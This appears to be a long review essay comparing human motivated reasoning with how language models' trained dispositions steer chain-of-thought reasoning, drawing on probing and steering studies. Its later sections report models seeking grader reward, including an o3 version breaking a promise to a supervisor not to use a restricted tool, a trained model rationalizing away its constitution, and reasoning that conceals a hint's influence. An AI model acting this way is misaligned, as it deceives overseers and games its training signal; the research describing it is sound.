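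Researchers gave 1,111 American adults a difficult problem about data. In one version, 223 people who used a cream for a skin rash got better and 75 got worse, while among people who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The correct comparison is between rates: 25% of those who used the cream got worse, compared with 16% of those who didn't. Someone who compares only 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, may wrongly conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime fell or rose, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants in each version, so that the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked and sometimes that it didn't.

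Overall, 59% of people got the problem wrong. Numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a tendency to use them carefully, helped a lot on the skin cream version but much less on the gun ban version when the correct answer was politically unwelcome. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics favored the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to give it than those whose politics favored the wrong one. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

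Kahan and colleagues explain this as selective effort. Numerate people start with the same tempting comparison as everyone else, and do the harder calculation only if that comparison gives an answer they don't want. People did something similar with the test strips. In this account, deliberation is part of motivated reasoning instead of a correction to it.

The claim that numeracy widens the gap has held up poorly. The original study estimated a 20-point increase with a margin of error of 16, so its data were compatible with a small effect. In 2017 Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported that they had failed to replicate the effect while testing a way to reduce bias. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), which Kahan runs, questioned whether their replication was convincing. In emails that Gelman (2018) published, Kahan objected that the sample was too small and varied too little in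 numeracy and ideology. Those objections were reasonable, but Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, used a large sample and fixed their analysis in advance, and they didn't replicate the effect either. In a Swedish version about refugees and crime, Therese Lind and colleagues found that more numerate people were less biased.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe the wider evidence on how reasoning ability relates to bias as divided. Some studies find that better reasoners are less biased, some find that they are better at defending what they already think, and some find no stable differences between people. The basic tendency to judge welcome information more favorably is much better established, and Hutmacher and colleagues consider it robust across topics and methods.

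### A wish or a belief?

Even a robust tendency to check unwelcome results more carefully may have nothing to do with wishes. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments can't separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of already believing it. People who support gun control, for example, generally want it to reduce crime, but they also believe that it does. When researchers reverse the result of a study, they make it both less welcome and more surprising to these people. Even someone who didn't care how the study turned out would check a surprising result more carefully.

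A calculation shows how much this objection could explain. Suppose a study of the death penalty is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one is right 50% of the time, by chance. The study reports that the death penalty deters murder. If a reader already gave deterrence a probability p, the chance that a sound study would report this was s = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). By Bayes's rule, the probability that the study is sound is now s / (s + 0.5). A believer with p = 0.9 should think the study 62% likely to be sound, and a skeptic with p = 0.1 should think it only 26% likely.

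But both should also move toward deterrence, the believer from 90% to about 95% and the skeptic from 10% to about 21%. The calculation reproduces the pattern in the death penalty experiments, where people gave unwelcome studies low marks and still moved toward the evidence, without representing anyone's wishes. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, used a formal model of both biased and Bayesian learning to work out which findings each can explain. The economists Benoît and Dubra (2016) go further in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, arguing that even groups who move apart after seeing the same evidence may be evaluating it without bias.

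These models take people's earlier beliefs as given, but a wish may have shaped those beliefs. If the skeptic got to 10% by reading only newspapers she agreed with, her overall opinion isn't reasonable, even though her response to the new study is.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to change what people want without changing what they have reason to believe. Some of the older studies that Kunda reviews do this fairly well. In one, researchers assigned each participant a future date with one of three people, then showed the participant a recorded discussion among the three. Participants liked their assigned date best. The assignment was no evidence that the person was likeable, so prior beliefs can't easily explain the difference. Kunda's own study of caffeine uses a comparison group instead. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article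 saying that caffeine endangered women's health. Men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but weren't at risk, showed no such difference.

Another approach is to hide the result. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) compares people who judge a study's methods without knowing what it found with people who do know. The first group shows what an unbiased judgment would look like. In a later experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024), participants first stated what they believed about a policy and whether they supported it. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, beliefs and wishes each contributed to bias. This isn't conclusive, because people may believe a policy works partly because they support it, or support it partly because they believe it works.

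Tappin, Pennycook and Rand also ran three experiments that statistically controlled for prior beliefs. Political identity still affected people's judgments, but they found no evidence that this effect was larger in better reasoners. Better reasoners did rely more strongly on their prior beliefs. This could explain why Kahan and colleagues saw a larger gap among numerate people, even if those people weren't protecting their standing in a group.

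The objection is a better reason to doubt the term "motivated reasoning" than to doubt the steering claim. That claim requires only a disposition that favors certain conclusions, and a strong belief can be one. This helps the comparison with language models, because it is unclear what would count as a wish in a model. But a belief that rests on good evidence should influence how someone reasons, so evidence of steering is not necessarily evidence of a fault.

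Recent experiments also suggest that partisan bias can weaken. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), people at first favored information from their own political side, but after getting feedback on which sources were accurate, they learned to trust the accurate ones regardless of party. They learned less well when a source's reliability was harder to judge. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment that gave people counterarguments tailored to the views they cared about most. Mild counterarguments made them less certain, while abusive ones made their attitudes more extreme. An insult isn't evidence about whether a policy works, so a theory based only on prior beliefs has trouble explaining why abuse had this effect.

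### Reasoning for an audience

*Why Do Humans Reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) offers a different explanation of biased reasoning. It argues that the ability to reason evolved mainly for argument. Speakers need to persuade people who don't already trust them, and listeners need to tell good arguments from bad ones so that they are harder to mislead. If this is right, people who look mostly for reasons that support their own side are using reasoning as it evolved to be used.

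The theory also predicts that people will be lazy about their own arguments and demanding about other people's. A speaker can start with a weak argument and improve it if anyone objects, which takes less effort than anticipating every objection. A listener has reason to be more careful, because accepting a weak argument may lead her to believe something false.

One prediction is that people reason better in groups, where others supply the objections. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in 1998 with the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over. Nine percent of people working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups succeeded only when at least one member would have solved the puzzle alone, about 40% of them would have succeeded. Discussion therefore seems to have led some groups to correct answers that none of their members would have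 reached alone.

Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier ran a more direct test in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using the choice blindness method from the experiments with faces. Participants solved five short problems and wrote an argument for each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other things, and none of its apples are organic. The correct conclusion is that some of the fruit in the shop isn't organic. Few people changed their answers while writing their arguments.

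Participants then saw an answer and an argument from someone else for each problem, along with a reminder of their own answer, and could change their minds. On one problem the researchers switched the two, so that the reminder showed an answer the participant hadn't given and the "other person's" argument was the participant's own. Among people who didn't notice the switch, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it was for a wrong answer, so hostility to a stranger doesn't fully explain the rejections.

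Kunda's theory starts with a wish for a certain conclusion. People have little reason to care whether imaginary fruit is organic, but here they seem to have favored an answer simply because they thought it was theirs. If so, reasoning can be steered toward a conclusion even when nothing is at stake in it.

However, the experiment led participants to believe both that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Some may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to that answer, without applying a stricter standard. Others may have spotted a mistake on a second reading, as they could have done even if they had known the argument was theirs. The percentages also leave out everyone who noticed the switch, who may have thought about their arguments more carefully to begin with. Participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, which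 is good evidence that people can be discerning about reasons they attribute to others, but 56% is probably too high an estimate of how many rejections were due to authorship alone.

The research on political arguments is hard for the theory to explain. If people evaluate others' arguments to learn from them, they shouldn't be so ready to dismiss good arguments from the other side. Mercier and Sperber reply that people who already hold an opinion respond to a challenge by looking for counterarguments, and so return to arguing for their own side. This is plausible, but then the theory predicts fair evaluation mainly when people have no opinion to defend, and the participants in the political experiments had opinions to defend.

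Critics have also objected that reasoning is useful even to someone with nobody to persuade, such as a hunter planning a route or a person deciding whether to move house. Mercier and Sperber accept that people reason alone, but regard this as a side effect of an ability that evolved for conversation. Experiments on students can show that people judge their own arguments less critically than other people's, but not how humans came to do so. The behavior could come from overconfidence, a wish to look consistent, or years of being contradicted by other people and seldom by oneself. Fiery Cushman has proposed that rationalization has another function, which is to help people form useful beliefs and desires from what they have already done.

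## How can fixed weights steer a long chain of thought?

In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, a wish affects people's thinking step by step. A language model's dispositions could affect its reasoning in a similar way. Its fixed weights can contain a tendency that slightly affects every token, even when a question is unfamiliar and they can't contain a ready-made answer to it.

### Two routes from question to answer

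Suppose a model receives a question q, writes a chain of thought c made up of n tokens, and then gives a one-token answer a, such as "yes." The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(c, a | q) = p(c<sub>1</sub> | q) × p(c<sub>2</sub> | q, c<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(c<sub>n</sub> | q, c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>n−1</sub>) × p(a | q, c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>n</sub>)

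The probability of a chain of thought is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model computes each of these with the same weights, so small effects multiply. If a disposition makes each of 100 tokens 2% more likely, the whole text becomes about seven times as likely (1.02<sup>100</sup> ≈ 7.2).

The same answer can follow many different chains of thought. Its overall probability is a sum over all of them:

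p(a | q) = Σ<sub>c</sub> p(c | q) p(a | q, c)

A disposition can affect the answer through either part of this sum. It can change p(c | q), how likely the model is to write a particular chain of thought, or p(a | q, c), how likely it is to give a particular answer after writing that chain.

Suppose that the model, when asked about a loan to a cousin, is equally likely to write mostly about risks or mostly about benefits. It advises against the loan 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, or 55% overall. A cautious disposition could raise this to 69% by making the model write mostly about risks 70% of the time. It could also reach 69% without changing the reasoning, by raising the chance of a "no" to 95% after mostly risks and to 43% after mostly benefits. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell which of these two ways produced the change.

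The second route exists because the model doesn't compute its answer from the written reasoning alone. A mechanism called attention lets each forward pass use activations from earlier positions in the text. When the model answers, it can use the question itself and anything it computed while reading the question or writing the reasoning, including information it never put into words. A single forward pass can compute only a limited amount, but a lean toward "no" is simple enough to form while the model is still reading the question, and it remains available at every later step.

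Researchers can partly separate the routes by replacing the written reasoning while keeping the question the same, as Cox and colleagues did in their anachronism task. If the answer changed, the text mattered, and if it didn't, the model may have relied on the other route.

### Where a disposition can act

A disposition can affect which consideration the model raises next. After writing "One thing to think about is," a cautious model is more likely to mention the cousin's unpaid debts than the help he gave last year. The disposition can also affect how the model weighs a point it has raised. If it calls the debts "a serious warning" instead of "a small worry," those words become input to everything it writes afterward. Finally, the disposition can affect whether the model explores a doubt, such as the cousin's new job, for a paragraph or drops it after a sentence.

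Finally, a disposition can strongly affect the model's conclusion by affecting when it stops. Suppose considerations for and against the loan are equally likely to come up, and the model stops as soon as those against outnumber those for. If that never happens, it lists 51 considerations and goes with the majority. The model will then advise against the loan about 89% of the time. Half of its chains of thought will contain only one consideration, and every sentence in them may be sound. This resembles the behavior of people who accepted a welcome medical result but repeated the test after an unwelcome one.

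### How a small lean adds up

Suppose a model lists a fixed number of considerations and chooses whichever of two options, A or B, has more in its favor. Without a disposition toward either option, each consideration is equally likely to favor A or B. A disposition toward A raises the probability that a consideration favors A from 0.50 to 0.55.

| Number of considerations | A wins without the lean | A wins with the lean |
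|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% |
| 51 | 50% | 76% |
| 501 | 50% | 99% |

After n considerations, A's average lead is 0.55n − 0.45n = 0.1n, and the random variation in the lead is typically about √n. After 51 considerations, the average lead is about 5 and the variation about 7, so B still often wins by luck. After 501, the average lead is about 50 and the variation about 22, so B rarely wins.

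If the model sometimes misjudged which option a consideration favored, but was equally likely to err in either direction, the errors would mostly cancel out over a long chain of thought. A consistent bias toward one option doesn't cancel out, so its effect grows as the model reasons for longer.

The lean has such a large effect here because the two options are evenly matched. Suppose instead that 60% of considerations would favor B without the lean, and the lean reduces this to 55%. B still wins 99% of the time over 501 considerations. But if only 52% would favor B without the lean, the same lean reduces this to 47%, and A's chance of winning rises from under 20% to about 91%. A small constant lean can therefore decide close questions with little effect on clear ones.

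The calculation also assumes that the considerations are independent, but in a real chain of thought they aren't, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones as input. If the correlation between any two considerations is 0.1, 501 of them carry only about as much information as ten independent ones, and A wins about 62% of the time. The outcome then depends more on how the reasoning happens to begin. Few questions have 501 relevant considerations, and sometimes one fact outweighs all the others.

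The model could correct the lean by going back over its considerations and discarding the weak ones. To restore the balance, it would have to discard about 18% of the points for A and none of those for B. But the same weights do the checking, so the checking may lean too. If the model checks only the points for B and discards a tenth of them, A's share rises from 55% to nearly 58%. Correction is more dependable when the model can test its reasoning against something its disposition doesn't affect, such as the result of running a program.

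### Where the lean comes from

Language models first learn to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Much of that text is people arguing for what they already believe, so a model might learn to argue the same way. However, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeats four studies of political reasoning with models that had not been given a persona, and concludes that they don't appear to mimic human motivated reasoning. But a model without a persona has not been assigned a political side, and it may have learned how people on both sides argue without favoring either.

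Anthropic's *Persona vectors* helps show how a learned tendency can act during a forward pass. It identifies patterns of activity in two small open-source models that control traits such as "evil". The weights and the text together produce such a pattern, and the pattern affects which tokens are likely to come next.

Reinforcement learning then changes these tendencies. When the grader scores only the answer, training reinforces every written step of a high-scoring attempt, whether or not it helped. If cautious wording tends to accompany good answers, training will make cautious wording more common.

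*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect using the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is:

Δz<sub>avg</sub> = Cov(w, z) / w<sub>avg</sub>

Here z is the level of the trait in an attempt, w is how strongly training reproduces that attempt, and Cov(w, z) measures how much the two vary together. Suppose half of a model's attempts are cautious, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If training copied only the successful attempts, 60% of the next round would be cautious, even though nobody rewarded caution. The paper's simulations give no reward for the trait itself and vary how closely it correlates with whatever does earn reward. Traits became more common when that correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

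Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward. If a model is trained on 100 kinds of task, that strategy might earn reward on all of them, whereas a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward only when that kind comes up.

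An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reaches the same conclusion. It explicitly assumes that reasoning about reward improves a language model's scores on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as more specific skills do. One reader objected that reasoning about the grader may help only a model that already has the skill each task requires, in which case training might just improve that skill.

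The dispositions a model has before reinforcement learning also matter, because training can reward only what the model tries. One result is what *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Developers can use reinforcement learning to strengthen dispositions they want. According to *Beneficial RL*, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations improved models on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks, compared with a baseline that used equal computing power.

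### Training a model to favor an option

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, directly tested whether training a disposition changes a model's reasoning. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, write its reasoning before each answer. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of four others, the model recommended one of two options (safe or risky, or an immediate payoff or a larger later one), and they always rewarded the same kind of option. The model answered each question 16 times, and training favored the highest-scoring attempt over the lowest-scoring one. They repeated this for ten rounds.

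The researchers then gave the model a constitution, a list of principles that required the opposite of what they had rewarded. With more training, the model followed the constitution less often and increasingly reinterpreted or downplayed the principles in its reasoning. In one example, the constitution required the model to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the immediate payoff and wrote of the later one, "I may not even need it in a year." In another, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead people to fight racism.

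In the four settings with a choice, Howe and Carroll rewarded the model only for its recommendation and format, yet its reasoning changed too. They trained the model in both directions on the same kinds of choice, and each time the reasoning came to support the rewarded option. This is good evidence for the steering claim, because changing the model's disposition changed its reasoning steps.

The extent of motivated reasoning is harder to measure. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One researcher rated 50 of them by hand, matching Gemini's score in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. But both raters knew what the constitution required, so they may have judged some of the reasoning harshly because it led to a violation. In the main version of the four choice tasks, the researchers also asked the tested model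 for its initial answer before taking it through the principles, which could lead it to defend that answer. When they removed that question, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on a single model, with about 60 test questions per setting.

The experiment also doesn't show how the disposition influenced the model's recommendation. The model may have reached the recommendation through biased reasoning, or training may have made the recommendation likely regardless of the reasoning it wrote. Howe and Carroll believe the model didn't need written reasoning to do these tasks, so both are possible.

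Howe and Carroll take the term "motivated reasoning" from Kunda and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, because a chain of thought can accurately record a biased process. But the rewards may have taught the model that the risky option was correct, which is closer to a belief than a wish. Psychologists also have trouble separating wishes from beliefs in people. A trained disposition of either kind can favor one conclusion over another, as a motive does in Kunda's account.

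### Habit or goal?

Such a disposition may be just a collection of habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. While the coin stayed there, this habit produced the same behavior as the goal of collecting the coin would have. If the coin moved, an agent with the habit would still run right, while an agent with the goal would go wherever it believed the coin was. In general, an agent with a goal will change its behavior as soon as its beliefs about how to achieve the goal change, as the commuter who plans does, whereas an agent with a habit will behave the same way until it has learned a new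 one.

Højmark and colleagues used this difference to test whether models try to satisfy their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded one style of programming and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The researchers didn't just state these preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. They then compared how often each copy used a given style, f:

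grader gap = rate<sub>f</sub>(grader prefers f, other authority doesn't) − rate<sub>f</sub>(other authority prefers f, grader doesn't)

The gap would be zero for a model with a fixed habit of using the style, since it would use it equally often in both copies, and large and positive for a model that tried to satisfy the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to side with the user, one with the grader and one with OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favored.

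They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as the run went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the corresponding gap stayed near zero or changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

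*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
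| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded completing the task. Most of the difference therefore came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. A fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises can't explain a difference this large. The behavior looks more like a general tendency to do whatever the model believes the grader rewards.

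The model often mentioned the grader in its reasoning. In a separate set of tests on two versions of o3, 30–32% of responses contained reasoning about the grader, but 39–42% ended in an action aimed at satisfying it, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of the grader.

The main evidence that this tendency grows with training comes from a single run, and it may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model receives, or on the kinds of tasks it trains on.

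A model that responds to its beliefs about the grader may do so only in some situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, but rely on habits that please users when it is in ordinary conversation. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that "values" may be a misleading metaphor because models' behavior depends so heavily on context. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean internal features that come between a model's input and its choice of tokens, without implying that the model feels desire.

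On that usage, calling a disposition a goal is reasonable to the extent that it predicts what a model will do on new tasks and after its beliefs change. The late version of o3 meets this standard fairly well in Højmark and colleagues' tests. Howe and Carroll's experiment doesn't test whether a model meets the standard, because a habit of favoring one kind of option would be enough to produce their results.

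A hundred small verbal habits could bias the answer as a goal could, shifting each consideration by the same five points. A change in the model's beliefs would distinguish the two. If the model warned against the loan to satisfy a grader that rewarded caution, it should stop once it believed that the grader preferred boldness, but if it warned out of habit, it would continue.

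## Do language models settle on an answer and then argue for it?

A disposition can steer a model's reasoning even if the answer is still open when the model starts writing. If the order claim is true, the answer is already fixed by then, and the reasoning can only defend it. Three 2026 studies looked for an answer in models' activations before the models wrote any reasoning, and two also tried to change that answer.

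### Reading the answer in advance

Cox and colleagues read the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step" in two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models. All five had been trained to follow instructions but had no special training in reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as Ralph speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a behavior is acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a set of clues about, say, the order of three books on a shelf. The researchers built each probe from 500 questions and tested it on another 500.

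They evaluated the probes by AUC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random question the model went on to answer "yes" than to a random one it went on to answer "no." The table compares the AUCs with how much written reasoning improved the models' accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
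| Acceptable behavior | 0.99–1.00 | None |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

The answers were most predictable on the two tasks where reasoning helped least. The models could apparently answer most of those questions in a single forward pass.

The probes must also have predicted many of the models' mistakes. The models got 11–19% of the questions about behavior wrong, so a probe that tracked only the correct answer would have scored well below 0.99.

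The researchers then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer straight away. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most a fifth of the answers. So the models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach the answer they had given.

### Pushing toward the other answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models along it at every token they generated. As a control, they steered with a random direction of the same size, at right angles to the probe's. They needed this control because strong enough steering in any direction can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing would change half its yes-or-no answers. With random steering, the share of answers that changed did tend to level off at around half. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than random steering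 in every combination of model and task, and the difference was greatest in the two largest models.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning failed in two main ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered Qwen model equated it with whistleblowing and answered that it is. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. A steered Gemma model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, but then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

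The invented premises look a lot like rationalization, but much of the steered reasoning was incoherent. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the reasoning, and they rechecked a random sample of 200 classifications. In that sample, 47 chains of thought had false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 had true premises that didn't support it, and 108 had both faults.

Cox and colleagues argue that when the model's conclusion didn't follow from its written reasoning, steering had affected the answer without going through that reasoning. That may be so, but they were still steering when the model wrote its final answer, so they may only have made one option more likely at that moment, as they acknowledge. A better test of whether the model settles on an answer before it reasons would be to steer it before the reasoning starts, then stop and see whether the effect lasts.

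On GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tested, the probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms. Even there, steering changed barely more answers than steering in a random direction. They suspect that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on what it writes, but their steering method may also work poorly on this model.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their probes predicted whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one, before it had written any reasoning. The AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both test sets, When2Call and BFCL, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

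The predictions became much worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered and were nearly perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

The researchers suggest that thinking may introduce uncertainty, which would explain the dip. But each of their probes read the activations at a single token, so the decision may have been readable elsewhere in the text throughout the dip. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that probes of this kind did little better than chance at reading answers during reasoning, while probes that combined many tokens did well.

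Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool, using a direction they had computed from activations before the reasoning. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 test cases.

| Model and test set | Pushed away from a tool | Pushed toward a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Same, with reasoning turned off | 18% | 29% |
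| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Same, with reasoning turned off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions at all.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark," but its only tool was set_volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume but that the user might want the song anyway, and then set the volume to 100.

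Two other models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into using a tool. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. Steering it away from a tool more often made it go back and forth. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, wrote nearly three times as much as it had without steering, and ended by asking for more information.

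Steering changed Qwen3-4B's decisions more often when the model reasoned than when it didn't. The order claim doesn't easily explain this. If the model had already decided and its reasoning only justified the decision, reasoning shouldn't have made the decision easier to change. A better explanation is that the researchers steered the model at every token, so longer reasoning gave the steering more steps to bias. If so, the experiment supports the steering claim more than the order claim.

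### A hint in the question

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted an influence, much as Nisbett and Wilson had done with shoppers and students. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint toward each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly just given, or a tag in the prompt marking the correct choice. If the model switched to the hinted option, the researchers called its reasoning motivated. They used a keyword search to exclude chains of thought that mentioned the hint.

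Before the model wrote anything, probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted option, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82. The researchers also tried to separate answers that the hint had changed from answers that the model would have given anyway. Probes applied before the reasoning did this about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

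This is good evidence for the report claim, because the hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it. It is weaker evidence for the order claim, because AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82 are low enough that the outcome could often still have changed. The probes may also have detected only that the model didn't know the answer, which would make it more likely to take a hint, and not a decision to take it. Consistent with this, the models most often resisted hints on algebra problems, where they could work out the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features are causal.

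They also trained probes to identify the hinted option. In two of the three models, the probes were over 86% accurate at the end of the reasoning, and accuracy stayed high when the model had rejected the hint. An option can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations even when the model is about to choose a different one.

### Predictable or settled?

A model's answer is predictable if someone can tell from the model's current state what the answer will be. It is settled if the model would give that answer no matter what reasoning it wrote next.

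A probe might predict a model's answer even when the model hasn't settled on one. Suppose someone asks two models whether 48 + 37 is more than 80. The first settles on its answer as soon as it reads the question, and would give it even if it then got the sum wrong. The second doesn't settle on an answer until it has written out the sum, but it always adds correctly. Both will say yes, and a probe might predict both answers equally well.

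A probe only needs to find something in the activations that correlates with the eventual answer. In the sentence about Iwo Jima, that could be a signal that an iPhone is out of place in the Second World War. Cox and colleagues checked which words their directions were associated with and tended to find general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than the answers themselves. Someone who spots the iPhone will almost certainly call the sentence anachronistic, but might change their mind on learning that Ralph was an actor on a film set. Misleading reasoning likewise changed more than half of the models' answers about anachronisms, and Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly," meaning they are open to revision.

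In their logic task, Gemma 2 9B got 65% of the questions right when it answered immediately and 90% right when it reasoned first, so its two answers must have differed on at least 24% of the questions. Yet the probe predicted the later answers fairly well (AUC 0.88), so the model's activations contained information about answers it wouldn't yet have given.

A probe applied during the reasoning may also detect the option a model is about to mention instead of its final answer. A model weighing several options writes their names, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They chose moments in a reasoning puzzle when Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong option and hadn't yet named the right one. One probe identified the option the model was about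 to mention 97% of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer from the same activations, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

The result didn't hold everywhere. Han and colleagues used a different kind of probe on Qwen3-8B, with general-knowledge questions, and could read the final answer much more easily than the next option. The probe also tracked the model's own answer when it was wrong. The model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, so we don't know which difference mattered. This makes the near-perfect predictions at the end of reasoning less impressive, because by then the model is about to act. It doesn't undermine the probes that Cox and colleagues read before the reasoning, when the model wasn't about to name an answer.

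Steering has a different limitation, because researchers push the model toward a decision from outside. The hypnosis experiment with the story of Dan showed that people can invent a reason for a planted feeling, but not how often they do so without hypnosis. Similarly, the set_volume case shows that a model can make up a justification for a decision researchers forced on it, but not that it normally reaches decisions that way. Both teams also kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering may have influenced the written reasoning directly.

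### Asking for an answer at every step

A more direct test is to interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions. On multiple-choice questions, about half the answers never changed, and when the model had to pick one tool from a list, its choice almost never changed. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens.

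This is similar to the two-response studies, in which people's final answers matched their first ones almost 90% of the time. Neither result shows that the later thinking was useless, because someone who guesses correctly and then checks the guess will give the same answer twice, even though the check could have changed the answer.

The choice of questions also matters. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only chains of thought that clearly improved the model's answer, and dropped questions the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. On the remaining questions, the model usually became confident of its final answer suddenly, often from one sentence to the next. This happened 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model, and 43–68% of the way through in GPT-OSS 20B. Before that point, models often became confident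 of a different answer and then abandoned it. Afterward, they kept expressing doubts and rechecking their work, with almost no effect on the answer.

So on questions that need reasoning, something like the order claim is false at the start and becomes true partway through. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds an even later transition in arithmetic with carrying. Probes could read information about the carried digits before the reasoning began, but the answer the model would have given usually became reliably correct only near the end.

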